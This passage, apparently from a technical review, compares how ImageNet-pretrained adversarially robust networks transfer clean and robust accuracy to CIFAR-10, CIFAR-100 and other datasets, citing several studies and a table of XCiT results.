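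With frozen features, the robust networks' advantage was 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but at most seven on the other ten datasets. Small images have little of the fine detail that ordinary networks rely on, which may explain the difference. The benefit is also uncertain, because Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test with ResNet-50s, where the ordinary ImageNet network reached 90.49% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the robust one 88.33%. They used a single ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, while Salman and colleagues chose the best of several ℓ2 budgets and architectures. The ordinary baselines in the two studies also differ by nine points.

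Some robustness also transfers. Although Shafahi and colleagues trained on no attacked CIFAR images in that test, the robust network's features gave 22.66% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 5/255, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network's. That is close to the robust network's 27% on ImageNet but far below the 53.11% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 directly. In other experiments, they retrained some layers of adversarially trained CIFAR networks on ordinary images. Robustness held when they retrained only the last layers but dropped suddenly when they also retrained deeper ones, so it seems to lie in the features and not in the final classification step.

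Robustness transfers less well as the new task becomes less similar to the original one, even when the images are of the same kind. In one experiment, CIFAR-100 was split into two sets of 50 classes. A robust network was trained on one set, and its final layer was then retrained on the other. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 25.16% on the original classes and 15.86% on the new ones.

The largest gains come from combining ImageNet features with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the small XCiT on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255:

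| Starting weights | Added images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 82.84 | 39.49 |
| Random | synthetic | 80.01 | 47.88 |
| Robust ImageNet network | none | 90.06 | 56.14 |

ImageNet pretraining added 16.7 points of robust accuracy, twice as much as the synthetic images did, and also raised clean accuracy. The synthetic images came from an early diffusion model, and later models would probably have helped more. Real images of the CIFAR-10 classes also help more than ImageNet pretraining when the network needs less data than a transformer. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.92% robust accuracy after pretraining on downsized ImageNet images, while Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% with the same architecture by adding 500,000 images like those in CIFAR-10.
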